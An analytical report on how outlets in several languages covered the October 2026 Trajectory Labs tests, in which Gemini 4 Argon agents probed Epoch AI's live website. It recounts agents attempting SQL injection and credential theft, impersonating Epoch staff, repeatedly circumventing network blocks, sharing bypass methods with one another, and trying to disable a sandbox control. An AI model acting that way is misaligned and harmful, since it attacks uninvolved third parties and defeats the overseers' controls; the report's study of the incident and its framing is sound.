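# How the international press reported the Trajectory Labs Gemini agent incident of November 2026

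## The October 2026 tests and the two published accounts

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, ran experiments on agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The company asked the agents for something that did not exist, and while looking for it they made unauthorised attempts to get into the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that had not agreed to take part. Both organisations published accounts in November. Technology outlets soon retold the story in several languages, including Chinese, Italian, Polish and Portuguese, and some wrote that the agents had slipped out of control.

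Depending on the article, a reader could conclude that the incident was a break-in or a poorly contained experiment. Much of that difference comes from framing, the choice of words, actors and facts that shapes what kind of event readers think a story is about. To judge the framing, one needs to know what happened and have some idea of what each organisation could see.

### The organisations, the benchmark and the model

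*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI's own report on the incident, gives the company's name as "Trajectory Labs, PBC" in its summary. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The company's October tests concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users do not want. Epoch AI called the work a "third-party alignment evaluation", meaning a check for misalignment by someone other than the model's developer. A Toronto nonprofit also called Trajectory Labs has run a shared office and events space for AI safety practitioners since January 2025. The shared name alone does not show that the two are the same organization.

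Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI models, data centres and chip sales, and measures what the models can do. On 23 October, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reported that Epoch AI's researchers had given six AI models eleven tasks from the institute's own work to find out whether AI could take over their jobs. Their verdict was "not yet". The same issue reported that Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the institute's overall measure of model ability. This was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and below Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI published the score in the same month that agents built on Gemini 4 Argon probed the institute's website.

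FrontierMath is an Epoch AI benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which researchers score different models. A model that has the official answers can score well without solving anything, and the benchmark then loses its value. Epoch AI's website is an obvious place to look for those answers.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that the first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders. Google presented the model partly as skilled at finding security flaws, saying at the time that it had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The main launch followed on 13 October, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish article on the tests. The same day, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly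 and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on its approach to the model's safety and security.

### The sequence of events

凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) is the most detailed retelling of Trajectory Labs' report. The technology site IT Home wrote the article, which appeared on 17 November on 凤凰网, a Chinese portal known in English as Phoenix. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, an Italian article from the same day, is shorter but adds some details. The two articles agree on the order of the main steps, but both appear to draw on the same company report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

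Trajectory Labs told the agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist. Punto Informatico reported that there were ten. The company wanted to see whether the model would cross safety limits to finish a job, so it left Google's built-in protections on and instructed the agents never to stop or give up. An agent could do the task honestly only by reporting that it had found no such answers. Because the protections were on, the guardrail-free access that Google gave to vetted defenders does not explain what happened next.

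Punto Informatico explained that the agents were allowed to look for the answers on Epoch AI's website, but that the methods they used were unauthorised. On the live public site, dozens of agents searched for administrators' usernames and passwords and for evaluation logs, the records of how models had performed on benchmarks. Agents also attempted SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input fields. 凤凰网 described these as attempts, and Epoch AI used the same word in the title of its own report.

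Epoch AI's staff noticed the unusual activity before Trajectory Labs contacted them. They set up what they called an agent hotline, through which the agents probing the site could send them messages in plain language. Hundreds of messages arrived over the next three hours. In some of them, 凤凰网 reported, agents posed as real Epoch AI employees. In others, they falsely claimed to be engineers and asked for information about the benchmark.

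Epoch AI had opened the channel to the staff for the agents, so the misconduct lay in the false identities and in what the agents asked for. It is unclear how common the deception was. 凤凰网 described "some" messages and "others" without giving a share for either, and agents may well have sent truthful messages that nobody reported. Even so, the impersonation became one of the best-known details. *Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança* (Tróia, 2026), a Portuguese article, includes it in its one-sentence summary, next to the agents' evasion of network blocks.

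The next morning Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the unauthorised attacks. Punto Informatico confirmed that the institute had already detected the attempts by then. Neither article explains how much Trajectory Labs knew during the probing, or whether anyone there was watching the agents. In the hours between detecting the attempts and being notified, Epoch AI presumably did not know who was behind them.

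The testing then moved to a local copy of Epoch AI's website. 凤凰网 described this as a joint decision to leave the live site alone, whereas Punto Informatico reported that Epoch AI gave permission for the test to continue in that form. The two accounts are compatible: in both, Epoch AI knew about the experiment from this point, and its live site was supposed to be off limits.

Even so, the agents reached the live site again. Some recognized that the site they were using was a copy, found the real one and connected to it. Trajectory Labs blocked the route they had used, and agents found another. The company then changed its own network settings to prevent direct connections to Epoch AI. After that, one agent still obtained material from the site indirectly. Punto Informatico specified that this material was public. The breach in that case was therefore bypassing a restriction to read it.

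During the first round, an agent could open the live site and still behave properly, but during the second, any contact with the site went against what the two organisations had arranged. It is unclear whether anyone had explained this to the agents. Punto Informatico used a subheading about agents ignoring instructions, but neither its article nor the one on 凤凰网 mentions an instruction to stay off the live site. Both describe only technical restrictions.

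Trajectory Labs also found that the agents had built a shared message board from resources available to them, where they exchanged ways to get around restrictions and exploit weaknesses. For example, 凤凰网 reported that one agent posted a method for getting past the protections of a deliberately vulnerable version of Epoch AI's website, and a second agent used the post to obtain credentials and open pages. Some agents also tried to get past the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs.

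The agents obtained working credentials for a stand-in site with deliberate security flaws. The article does not specify whether this site was the local copy or a separate target. Either way, the episode is not evidence that anyone's real password leaked.

The board also affects how the tests can be interpreted. If agents pass methods to one another, their actions are no longer independent observations. When ten agents get round a block, each may have found its own way, or one may have found a way that the other nine copied. The number of agents that broke a rule is therefore a weaker measure of how readily a single agent would break it alone. It is unclear when the agents started using the board. 凤凰网 mentioned it after describing the renewed contact with the live site, but presented it as a finding from later analysis, so the agents may have been using it before that contact.

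For the last round, Trajectory Labs moved the agents into a sandbox with no internet connection. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The agents tried to switch off a simulated control on network access. Switching it off would not have connected them to a real network, so this round put no outside organisation at risk, but their behaviour resembled what they had done when they could reach a real network.

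Trajectory Labs suspended testing on 2 November, according to GeekWeek, which placed the suspension after the attempts to disable blocks in isolated environments. That order implies that the company had already run the sandbox round. GeekWeek referred to the suspension of "all" safety tests in one passage and of the experiments in another, which leaves some doubt about whether the company stopped all its safety testing or only these experiments. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico mentioned a suspension.

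### Separating the three October events

Epoch AI counted three events in October 2026. The retellings of Trajectory Labs' report describe a continuous experiment with several stages, so matching those stages to the three events requires some inference.

The first event, the easiest to identify, is the probing of the live site that led to the hotline and to the notification the next morning. The second is probably the agents' return to the live site after the move to the local copy. The third could be either the renewed connection after Trajectory Labs had blocked the first route or the later case in which one agent obtained public material indirectly. Epoch AI may have treated two of these contacts as one event. It may also have missed the indirect one at first, since such a visit would have been harder to trace to the agents, or counted an episode that the journalists merged with the first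 round. The sandbox round cannot be among the three, because the agents had no internet connection and could not have reached Epoch AI's site.

Punto Informatico dated the test to the end of October, but neither it nor 凤凰网 gave a day for any single stage. Trajectory Labs later advised other researchers to use sandboxes even for models already open to the public, which suggests that it had been testing the public release and so started no earlier than the model's launch on 13 October. The latest date is firmer, since Epoch AI put all three events in October and the suspension followed on 2 November. The events thus fall within less than three weeks, or within the last few days of October if Punto Informatico is right.

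| Stage | Contact with the live site | Likely place in Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|
| Probing before the notification | Yes | First event |
| First return from the local copy | Yes | Second event |
| Return by another route after a block | Yes | Third event, or part of the second |
| Indirect retrieval by one agent | Yes, of public material | Third event, or not counted |
| Sandbox round | No | None |

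### The two accounts as documents

Epoch AI called its account an incident report and stated in the full title that the attempts took place during a third-party alignment evaluation. It signed the report "The Epoch AI Team". In a two-sentence summary, Epoch AI describes the three events, the company involved, the probing of the site and the impersonation of staff, then assures readers that no private data was accessed. The summary mentions neither Google nor Gemini. The report was out by 18 November, when GeekWeek relayed a caveat from it.

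The coverage identifies Trajectory Labs' account less clearly. 凤凰网 called it a report in one place and a blog post in another, and gave no title, publication date or individual author. It was public by 17 November. The material the article takes from it is part incident report and part lessons for the profession. The company acknowledged faults in its procedure and said it had begun to draw up safety standards for such experiments.

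The two organisations had access to different evidence. Epoch AI could see the requests that reached its servers and the messages that came through its hotline. It could also examine its own systems afterwards, so it is the better source on whether the agents got hold of anything. It could not directly see the task, the agents' instructions or the traffic on their message board. Trajectory Labs had written the task and controlled the environment in which the agents ran, so it could reconstruct what they did between requests. Epoch AI had to find out what those requests set off inside its own systems.

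Each organisation therefore relied on the other for some of its facts. Epoch AI stated, according to GeekWeek, that it had not independently verified which models took part, and it presumably got the name Gemini 4 Argon from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs could hardly have known when Epoch AI detected the agents, or why it set up the hotline, unless Epoch AI had told it. Where the two accounts agree on these points, they do not independently confirm each other. Each organisation could check the other's account on fewer points, including the contact with the live site and the false identities, which left traces at both organisations.

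Epoch AI's caveat about the models is the clearest statement in either account of something its writers did not know. 凤凰网 reports no comparable statement from Trajectory Labs. The closest is the company's general remark that the industry has no uniform safety standards for such tests, and that tests of capable agents can easily spill over onto real systems and real people.

The two accounts do not contradict each other on any event, as far as the summary and the retellings show, but they differ in scope. Epoch AI treated the affair as three incidents on its own website and could not see anything that happened without contact with that site. Trajectory Labs treated it as an experiment on the model's behaviour, in which the message board and the sandbox round mattered as much as the attempts on the live site. Epoch AI's title accordingly presents "AI agents" as the actors and "our website"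 as the target, while the Trajectory Labs report, as the press relayed it, named the model and described how the agents responded to each new restriction.

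## How the story passed from the reports to the press

Epoch AI's report was online by Saturday 14 November, the date of a copy held in a search index. The earliest articles with a known date, in Italian and Chinese, appeared the following Tuesday, and articles in Polish and Portuguese were out by Wednesday evening. At least one of these outlets worked from an English article on the security news site BleepingComputer, and there are signs that others did too.

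### The chronology

Trajectory Labs' own report has no firm date, but Epoch AI had publicly named the company in connection with the events before 17 November.

凤凰网 posted the IT Home article at 17:54 Beijing time on 17 November (10:54 in Rome and 4:54 in New York). Punto Informatico published Luca Colantuoni's article the same day. Geekweek Interia's Polish article *Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy*, cited earlier under another title, was online by 9:22 the next morning and may have been published the evening before. Tróia's article in PCGuia has a publication time of 19:30 on 18 November, but its last recorded edit was five hours earlier, so the magazine probably scheduled it.

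The BleepingComputer article, *Gemini AI agents repeatedly bypassed safeguards to attack real website*, is harder to date. Punto Informatico links to it without giving its date or author, so it can be dated with certainty only to 17 November or earlier. If IT Home also used it, BleepingComputer must have published it before dawn in New York that day. Because BleepingComputer is an American site, 16 November or earlier would then be more likely.

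| Outlet | Language | Date (November 2026) | Kind of outlet | Source named | Link to a first-hand account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BleepingComputer | English | By 17 | Security news site | Not established | Not established |
| Punto Informatico | Italian | 17 | Technology news site | BleepingComputer | No |
| IT Home, on 凤凰网 | Chinese | 17 | Technology news site, on a general portal | Trajectory Labs' report and blog post | No |
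| DoNews | Chinese | 17 | Technology and business news site | None | No |
| Geekweek Interia | Polish | By 18 | Technology section of a general portal | "Published reports" | Not established |
| PCGuia (Tróia) | Portuguese | 18 | Computing magazine | Not established | Not established |

IT Home and 凤凰网 share a row in the table because they carried the same text. According to a notice under the article, a user of Dafeng Hao, the portal's self-publishing platform, uploaded it, and 凤凰网 only provides storage. The article's appearance on a well-known portal is therefore no evidence that an editor there checked it. The DoNews entry is a brief that the site labels as machine-generated. It repeats figures found in IT Home's article and went online a minute before that article reached 凤凰网.

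### BleepingComputer as a common source

Punto Informatico names BleepingComputer at the foot of its article and links to it. The article's only other link on the subject leads to Punto Informatico's own earlier piece about Gemini 4 Argon. A reader who wanted to check a detail would therefore have to go through another press article to find either organisation's account.

IT Home credits Trajectory Labs' report and blog post and does not mention BleepingComputer. It introduces its description of the experiment with "据IT之家了解" (roughly "as IT Home understands"), which does not identify a source. It also quotes two passages from the company. The credit and the quotations do not show that anyone at IT Home opened the blog post, because a journalist could have taken both from another article.

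IT Home and Punto Informatico probably shared an English source, because their opening sentences are very similar. Punto Informatico wrote in Italian that the agents tried several times to access a public site using unauthorised methods, and IT Home wrote in Chinese that they repeatedly used unauthorised means to access a real institution's systems. Two writers separately summarising a long technical report could both have chosen to describe repeated, unauthorised attempts at access, but these two were more likely translating similar English sentences.

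The order of the material supports the same conclusion, though most of it is weak evidence because any chronological account would put the move to the local copy before the agents' return to the live site, and the first block before the second. The placement of the agents' shared message board is more informative. The board has no fixed place in that sequence, yet both articles introduce it immediately after describing how one agent retrieved material indirectly.

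Neither article can be a translation of the other. Punto Informatico gives the number of invented problems, dates the test to late October and reports that Google had been informed, none of which is in IT Home's version. IT Home describes the agent hotline and the sandbox round, which Punto Informatico leaves out, and includes the company's recommendations on standards, which Punto Informatico reduces to general advice to use sandboxes. The two articles also give different numbers of agents. The simplest explanation is that the two writers chose different details from the same longer text.

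That text could be BleepingComputer's article, which Punto Informatico certainly used. It could also be Trajectory Labs' report, if BleepingComputer followed the report's wording and order closely and IT Home worked from the report directly. The similarities between the Italian and Chinese articles would be much the same in either case, so BleepingComputer is only a probable source for IT Home's article.

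The titles are a weaker clue. BleepingComputer, IT Home, DoNews and PCGuia all describe the agents as attacking or trying to break into a "real" website, whereas Epoch AI wrote "our website". Someone describing the incident from the testers' side would naturally say "real", because there was also an imitation site, so the word could have come from either Trajectory Labs or BleepingComputer.

### Whether BleepingComputer used both accounts

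Epoch AI is a better source than Trajectory Labs on whether the agents obtained anything. If BleepingComputer read only Trajectory Labs' report, every article that depended on BleepingComputer's coverage would have relied on a source that lacked Epoch AI's account.

Nothing in the Italian article must have come from Epoch AI. Even the detail that the institute had already detected the attempts could have come through Trajectory Labs. Neither Punto Informatico nor IT Home repeats Epoch AI's division of the affair into three events, its assurance about private data, or its caveat about the models, which would be better signs that an outlet had drawn on its report.

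IT Home gives the hotline's English name in brackets and an exact total of 487 messages. Epoch AI could have counted the messages that arrived, but Trajectory Labs could also have counted them in its agents' records or copied the figure. The hotline passage therefore suggests that information from Epoch AI reached IT Home by some route, but it does not show that BleepingComputer, or anyone else along the way, had read the institute's report.

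Both articles are consistent with a source based mainly on Trajectory Labs' report, but they do not show whether BleepingComputer also consulted Epoch AI's. Punto Informatico's article is very short, so it could easily have omitted the caveat and the assurance even if its source had both.

### The Polish article and the documents

Geekweek Interia is the outlet most likely to have gone back to the original accounts. Its writer, Krzysztof Sulikowski, attributes the findings to "published reports", in the plural, and includes two facts missing from both the Italian and Chinese articles: the suspension of testing on 2 November and Epoch AI's caveat about the models.

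The caveat is the stronger evidence because it must have originated with Epoch AI. Sulikowski either read the institute's report or used an article by someone who had. Trajectory Labs made the decision to suspend, so the company's report is the obvious source for that detail.

BleepingComputer may have included both facts, in which case Colantuoni and the writer at IT Home each left both out. That is easy to believe of the Italian article but less likely of IT Home's, which covers the company's admission of faults, its advice to other researchers and its plans for safety standards. News that the company had stopped testing would have fitted naturally among these. Sulikowski may instead have used a different English article that combined the two reports.

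The Polish article also shares material with the Chinese one. Both describe the experiment as a test of how agents behave with the protections in Google's API (the interface through which other software uses a model) switched on. Both say the agents had to obtain "official" answers, a word that Punto Informatico does not use. Both also quote the instruction to keep going, but the order differs. The Chinese article has "never stop, never give up", and the Polish one has "NEVER give up and NEVER stop". The capitals seem to come from the original English prompt. Chinese has no capital letters, so IT Home could not have kept them even if its source had them.

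Sulikowski may have started from an English article and then consulted one or both reports, as technology journalists commonly do with foreign stories. The overlap with IT Home would then come from a shared English source, and the two additional facts from the reports. The evidence fits equally well with his having read both reports and no press article, since the shared phrases could be Trajectory Labs' own.

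PCGuia's source for the story is unknown. Everything in the summary of Tróia's article could have come from BleepingComputer, from Trajectory Labs' report or from another outlet's retelling. The article's date does not narrow this down, because all of these were available by the evening of 18 November.

### Large news organisations

Five English-language news searches returned no article on the October tests from a large news organisation. Most of the outlets that covered the tests were specialist technology sites, and the general portals in the table carried the story in a technology section or on a self-publishing platform.

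For comparison, The Straits Times published an earlier story about Gemini on the morning of 19 September. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) carried a Wall Street Journal report about a test in May. Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation company, was testing Gemini's hacking skills when the model found public information online, guessed credentials and got into three websites that it treated as part of the test. Deccan Chronicle published *Google's Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, about four hours after The Straits Times. The Russian security press covered the story the next day in Antipov (2026), *Gemini самостоятельно вышла из полигона и взломала три реальные компании*.

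In the September story, the model had got into other organisations' systems, Google's vice-president of security engineering had spoken about it on the record, and it was the first known case involving the company's AI. The November accounts came from a testing company and a research institute and described attempts, and readers had already heard of Gemini reaching real websites during a test. Any of these differences could explain why large newsrooms showed less interest, if they did, but no editor is known to have given a reason.

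The two stories also spread differently. A news agency supplies one text to many clients, who can print it with few changes, so readers in different countries may get almost the same article. In November, Punto Informatico and IT Home each wrote their own version in another language, choosing which facts to keep and how to word them. Coverage can then differ more between countries, even where the outlets began with the same English article.

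The stories are similar enough to be easily confused. Three Russian-language searches for the November story found nothing about it, but they did find Antipov's article on the break-ins during Irregular's test. That article does not count as Russian coverage of the October tests. Its appearance does show that the search index includes at least some of the Russian security press, so the lack of a Russian result is slightly more informative than it would otherwise be.

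### The limits of the sample

Punto Informatico links to the BleepingComputer article, the only article that another outlet is known to have used, yet two searches for its title failed to return it. The searches may also have missed reports by newspapers or news agencies, so they do not establish that large news organisations ignored the story or that no Russian outlet covered it.

Another weakness is that the systematic searches were only in English and Russian. The Italian, Chinese, Polish and Portuguese articles came from individual leads, and nobody searched systematically in German, French, Spanish or Japanese. The story may therefore not have spread mainly in the languages listed in the table, and the one Polish article may not be typical of the Polish press.

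The dated articles also come from only two days. Quick rewrites of a foreign report tend to appear before pieces that involve interviews or a careful reading of the documents, so a sample that ends on 18 November probably contains too many rewrites. It also cannot show whether any outlet later corrected its article or went back to Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI with questions.

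## What the headlines said in each language

Many people see only a story's headline, in search results or on a shared link. Depending on which headline about the October tests they saw, these readers would have got different ideas of who had acted, whether the agents had succeeded or only tried, and whether it had happened during a test.

| Where the title appeared | Original | Literal translation | Attempt stated | Test stated |
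|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, full title, without its opening label | AI agents attempted exploits on our website during a third-party alignment evaluation | – | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI, search and social media | AI agents attempted exploits on our website | – | Yes | No |
| BleepingComputer | Gemini AI agents repeatedly bypassed safeguards to attack real website | – | No | No |
| Punto Informatico | Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni | Gemini 4 Argon agents can get round the restrictions | No | No |
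| IT Home, before the colon | 谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控 | Google Gemini 4 Argon safety test loses control | No | Yes |
| IT Home, after the colon | 40个AI智能体擅自攻击真实网站，还互相分享漏洞 | 40 AI agents attack real website without permission, also share vulnerabilities with each other | No | No |
| DoNews | Gemini 4 Argon智能体被曝绕过安全限制攻击真实网站 | Gemini 4 Argon agents revealed to bypass safety limits, attack real website | No | No |
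| Geekweek Interia, search | Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy | Gemini slipped out from under control. Researchers had to stop the tests | No | Yes |
| Geekweek Interia, social media | Niewinny asystent? Gemini podszywał się pod ludzi i próbował wykraść dane | An innocent assistant? Gemini impersonated people and tried to steal data | Yes | No |
| Geekweek Interia, page headline | Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Agent zrobi wszystko, by osiągnąć cel | Gemini slipped out from under control. The agent will do everything to reach its goal | No | No |
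| PCGuia (Tróia), search and social media | Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança | Gemini 4 Argon tries to invade real site during safety tests | Yes | Yes |

BleepingComputer's wording comes from the web address in Punto Informatico's link. Such addresses usually repeat the headline, though some keep an earlier version.

Every press title names Google, Gemini or both. None names Trajectory Labs, which had set the model to work, or Epoch AI, whose website it had probed. Epoch AI's own title mentions "our website" but names no model.

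### Epoch AI's title and the English report

An exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Epoch AI wrote "attempted exploits", which means that the agents had tried such techniques but doesn't suggest that any had worked. The rest of the full title gives the setting in specialist language that a newcomer may not recognise as describing a safety test.

Like the press, the institute did not mention the test in the shorter title it used in search results and on social media. That title ends at "our website".

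In BleepingComputer's title, "bypassed" means that the agents got past the safeguards, while "to attack" gives only their purpose. An attack can fail, so the title does not strictly claim that the agents broke into anything. But it lacks the word "attempted", and a hurried reader could easily assume that they did. The word "safeguards" is also unclear, since it could mean the protections that Google built into the model, the network blocks that Trajectory Labs added or the defences of Epoch AI's website.

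English headlines have room to include the outcome. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026), published on 1 October about a different incident, covers both the attempt and its failure with "tried and failed". The word "rogue" is not restrained, but the headline makes clear that the agents did not get in.

### "Can" in Italian and "tries" in Portuguese

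Punto Informatico used the verb *possono* ("can") in its headline, so a reader learns what Gemini 4 Argon agents are able to do, but not whether anyone saw them do it, when, or under what instructions.

People usually read a plural noun followed by "can" as a general statement. "Wasps can sting more than once" is about wasps in general, and "Gemini 4 Argon agents can get round the restrictions" sounds like a statement about the agents in ordinary use. The agents did get round the restrictions in the October tests, so the statement is true in the weak sense that whatever happened once was possible. But in those tests they had an impossible task and an instruction never to give up. Neither the Italian nor the Chinese article reports a comparison with ordinary tasks, so the general statement goes beyond the evidence in either.

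The line under the headline goes further, with the claim that the agents can also find a way to "accedere a siti reali anche senza autorizzazione" ("access real sites even without authorisation"). The plural *siti* implies several websites, but the incident involved one. *Accedere* is also ambiguous, since Italians use it both for opening a web page and for logging in to an account. The agents reached public pages on the live site after Trajectory Labs had tried to keep them off it, but a reader could just as well picture them inside a private system.

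Luca Colantuoni mentions the test in the article's first sentence and writes that the agents "tried several times" to gain access, so anyone who read that far would learn about the specific event. But the generalisation in the headline was not a slip, because he repeats it in his closing paragraph, where he writes that AI agents, not only Gemini 4 Argon, "often" manage to get round protections and reach real sites.

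PCGuia's titles are the closest in the press to Epoch AI's full title, because both include an attempt and a test. The longer headline, on the page itself, reads "Agentes de inteligência artificial da Google ignoram limites de segurança e tentam invadir site ..." ("Google's artificial intelligence agents ignore safety limits and try to invade real site during tests"). *Invadir* ("invade") sounds dramatic in English but is an everyday Portuguese verb for breaking into a computer system.

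In the longer version, "of Google" could suggest that Google was running the agents, although Tróia's one-sentence summary calls the tests independent. "Ignore" also fits a rule better than a barrier, because an agent can disregard an instruction to stay away from a website but has to find a way around a network block. The word may therefore imply disobedience that nobody has documented, as does Punto Informatico's subheading, "Gli agenti AI ignorano le istruzioni" ("AI agents ignore the instructions").

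### Geekweek Interia's three titles

Besides the headline readers see at the top, a web page's code can hold a title for search engines and browser tabs, and others for the previews that social networks show when someone shares a link. Geekweek Interia used different texts in these places. In its code, the title for X is the same as the one for search engines, so the "innocent assistant" would appear on other networks, such as Facebook.

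Giving one article several titles is fairly common. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), an Axios article on the September story about Gemini, also has three. In the page headline, Google's AI "hacked" three companies; in the search title, Gemini "accessed" them; and in the social media title, the incident is only a "mishap". The wording varies considerably in strength, but all three titles mention testing, while only one of Geekweek's does.

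That one is the search title. In its first sentence Gemini slips out of control, and in its second researchers "had to" stop the tests. Readers may infer that the first caused the second, and perhaps picture people rushing to halt something still under way. Further down the page, Sulikowski wrote more calmly that Trajectory Labs "suspended" testing after a series of unauthorised actions. A company can suspend work as a precaution, but "had to" implies that it had no choice.

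Of the three titles, only the social media one explicitly describes an attempt. Polish verbs come in pairs, one for completed actions and one for ongoing or repeated ones. Both verbs here, *podszywał się* ("impersonated") and *próbował* ("tried"), are of the second kind, so the grammar does not suggest that anyone fell for the impersonation or that any data left Epoch AI.

The title is worded more loosely than the article. Sulikowski wrote in his introduction that the agents impersonated employees, but the title uses "people", which could also mean that a machine was passing itself off as human. "Tried to steal data" is stronger than the article's phrase about looking for sensitive data. "Assistant" may be the most misleading word, because Google also sells Gemini to the public as an everyday assistant. A reader could easily think of the app on their phone, when the October tests involved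 agents that a safety company had given a task designed to tempt them.

The headline on the page keeps the first sentence of the search title but replaces the second, which mentioned the researchers and the tests, with a prediction that the agent "will do everything to reach its goal". Poles say *zrobić wszystko, by* ("do everything to") of politicians and football coaches without meaning it literally, so part of this is ordinary exaggeration. Even so, the sentence describes the agent's character. The Italian headline says agents have an ability, and the Polish one adds that the agent has the will to use it. The phrase "its goal" also leaves out that the researchers had chosen the goal and told the agents to keep pursuing it.

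The subject then broadens down the page. The headline refers to Gemini and "the agent", and the photo caption is a question about whether the agents will stop at nothing. The first subheading, "Dla realizacji celu sztuczna inteligencja zrobi wszystko" ("To achieve its goal, artificial intelligence will do everything"), is a statement about AI in general rather than about agents built on one model.

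A reader arriving from a search engine could see the words "out of control" five times before the main article begins: in the search title, the description beneath it, the page headline, the introduction and the photo caption. But the introduction's first sentence adds facts missing from the headline, placing the events in "October safety tests" and describing the agents as "repeatedly" trying to break into Epoch AI's servers.

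### "Out of control" in Polish, Russian and Chinese

The Polish phrase *wymknąć się spod kontroli* means "to slip out from under control". The verb *wymknąć się* can describe a guest leaving a party unnoticed or a plate sliding from wet hands. Polish speakers use the whole phrase for fires, costs, protests and quarrels. It normally implies that somebody has lost control of something and that matters may get worse, but it doesn't imply any intent to escape.

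When Gemini is the subject, especially next to a sentence about an agent pursuing a goal, the older picture may return and readers may imagine something sneaking past a guard. Sulikowski's grammar in the introduction makes that reading less likely. He used *agenty* as the plural of "agent", with a matching verb, whereas Polish uses *agenci* for human agents such as spies or estate agents. A Polish reader can tell from the ending alone that these agents are software. The singular *agent* in the headline has no such marker.

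The Russian equivalent, *выйти из-под контроля*, has the same structure but uses a plainer verb, "to go out". It also suits fires and crowds, and it suggests stealth less strongly. No Russian headline on the October tests has turned up, so it is not yet known whether Russian editors used the phrase for them. Three Russian headlines on the September story did not use it.

Antipov wrote that Gemini "самостоятельно вышла из полигона и взломала три реальные компании" ("on its own went out of the test range and hacked three real companies"). A *полигон* is a proving ground, originally a military one, but here it means the testing environment. The phrase about control uses the same verb, "go out", but here Gemini leaves a place rather than anyone's authority. "On its own" makes the exit sound like a decision, but the summary line attributes the events to an error in the test environment that led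 the model to mistake real servers for part of its task.

AiF's *WSJ: Gemini совершила взлом трех компаний во время тестирования* (2026) translates as "WSJ: Gemini committed a break-in of three companies during testing". Russian speakers often use *совершить* ("commit") for crimes, so the wording sounds a little like a police report. But the headline also names the Wall Street Journal as its source and mentions the test. Miskevich's *Gemini взломала сайты трех компаний через подбор пароля* (2026), or "Gemini hacked the sites of three companies through password guessing", leaves out both and gives the method instead.

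All three used words for a completed break-in, which was accurate because in that case the model had got in. Their blunt wording therefore doesn't show how the same outlets would have described the October attempts.

The Chinese word 失控 combines the characters for "lose" and "control". People use it to describe skidding cars, tempers and epidemics. It doesn't describe anything escaping or leaving, and by itself it doesn't specify who lost control.

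The grammatical subject makes an even bigger difference. In IT Home's headline the safety test goes out of control, whereas in Geekweek's Gemini does. People design and run tests, so the Chinese wording, which is close to "safety test goes wrong", leaves room for the idea that the testers made mistakes. Which testers is less clear, because the headline opens with Google's name and never mentions Trajectory Labs, so readers could take the test for Google's own.

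After the colon in IT Home's headline, the agents become the subject. IT Home describes them with the adverb 擅自, which means acting without permission where permission was needed, as when an employee leaves a post without asking. The headline uses the verb 攻击 ("attack") without any word for trying, although the article repeatedly uses 试图 ("try to"). Like BleepingComputer's "attack", 攻击 does not state that the agents got in.

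### How "escape" and "bypass" differ from "out of control"

Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, described the September story as an escape, as did The Straits Times with its "first known breakout". This wording is stronger than "out of control" in one respect, because it implies that the model crossed a boundary that had confined it. "Broke out" also suggests force, but the line beneath Geller's headline traces the incidents to defects in the testing environment, which suggests that the boundary already had gaps.

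Being out of control is different from escaping. A program could defy its operators without leaving its sandbox, or leave the sandbox while someone could still switch it off. Sulikowski's introduction uses both ideas, saying that the agents slipped out of control and, a few lines later, that they were escaping from the test environment ("uciekania ze środowiska testowego"). No press title on the October tests uses a word for escape. This difference in wording doesn't establish whether either description fits what happened.

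"Bypass" is the most modest of these expressions. Like the Italian *aggirare* and the Chinese 绕过, it describes going around an obstacle. All three words imply that a barrier existed and that the agents got past it, but they leave open whether the agents reached what lay beyond or whether the operators could still stop them. A reader can check a claim of bypassing by asking which barrier the writer meant and looking for evidence that it failed. "Out of control" is harder to check because it is vaguer about who had control, and of what.

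DoNews used a modest verb, but the words around it could make the story sound like an exposé. Its headline closely matches BleepingComputer's, with agents that bypass safety limits and attack a real website, but it omits "repeatedly" and adds 被曝. This expression means that someone has revealed a fact, often a discreditable one, and its passive form allowed DoNews to leave out who had done so. A reader could think that a journalist or a whistleblower had uncovered the incident, but Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI had both published it themselves.

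## Whether the agents "escaped control"

"Out of control" is vague partly because it can mean that the agents left a closed environment, that they broke limits somebody had set for them, or that the people running them could not stop them. The October tests give good evidence that the agents broke limits, but little evidence that they left a closed environment. The way the tests ended suggests that Trajectory Labs could stop the agents once it decided to.

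### Whether there was an enclosure to leave

Punto Informatico reported that the agents were free to use Epoch AI's website during the first round, so they did not escape by trying to find administrators' passwords there, although doing so was misconduct.

The move to the local copy created a partial barrier, which the agents got past. IT Home, in its article on 凤凰网, mentioned a network redirection that would normally have kept the agents off the real site. Much of the rest of the internet apparently stayed open to them, since one agent could later obtain Epoch AI's public pages indirectly. GeekWeek described agents "escaping from the test environment", which fits this stage better than any other, but only if "environment" means the sites where the testers wanted the agents to work.

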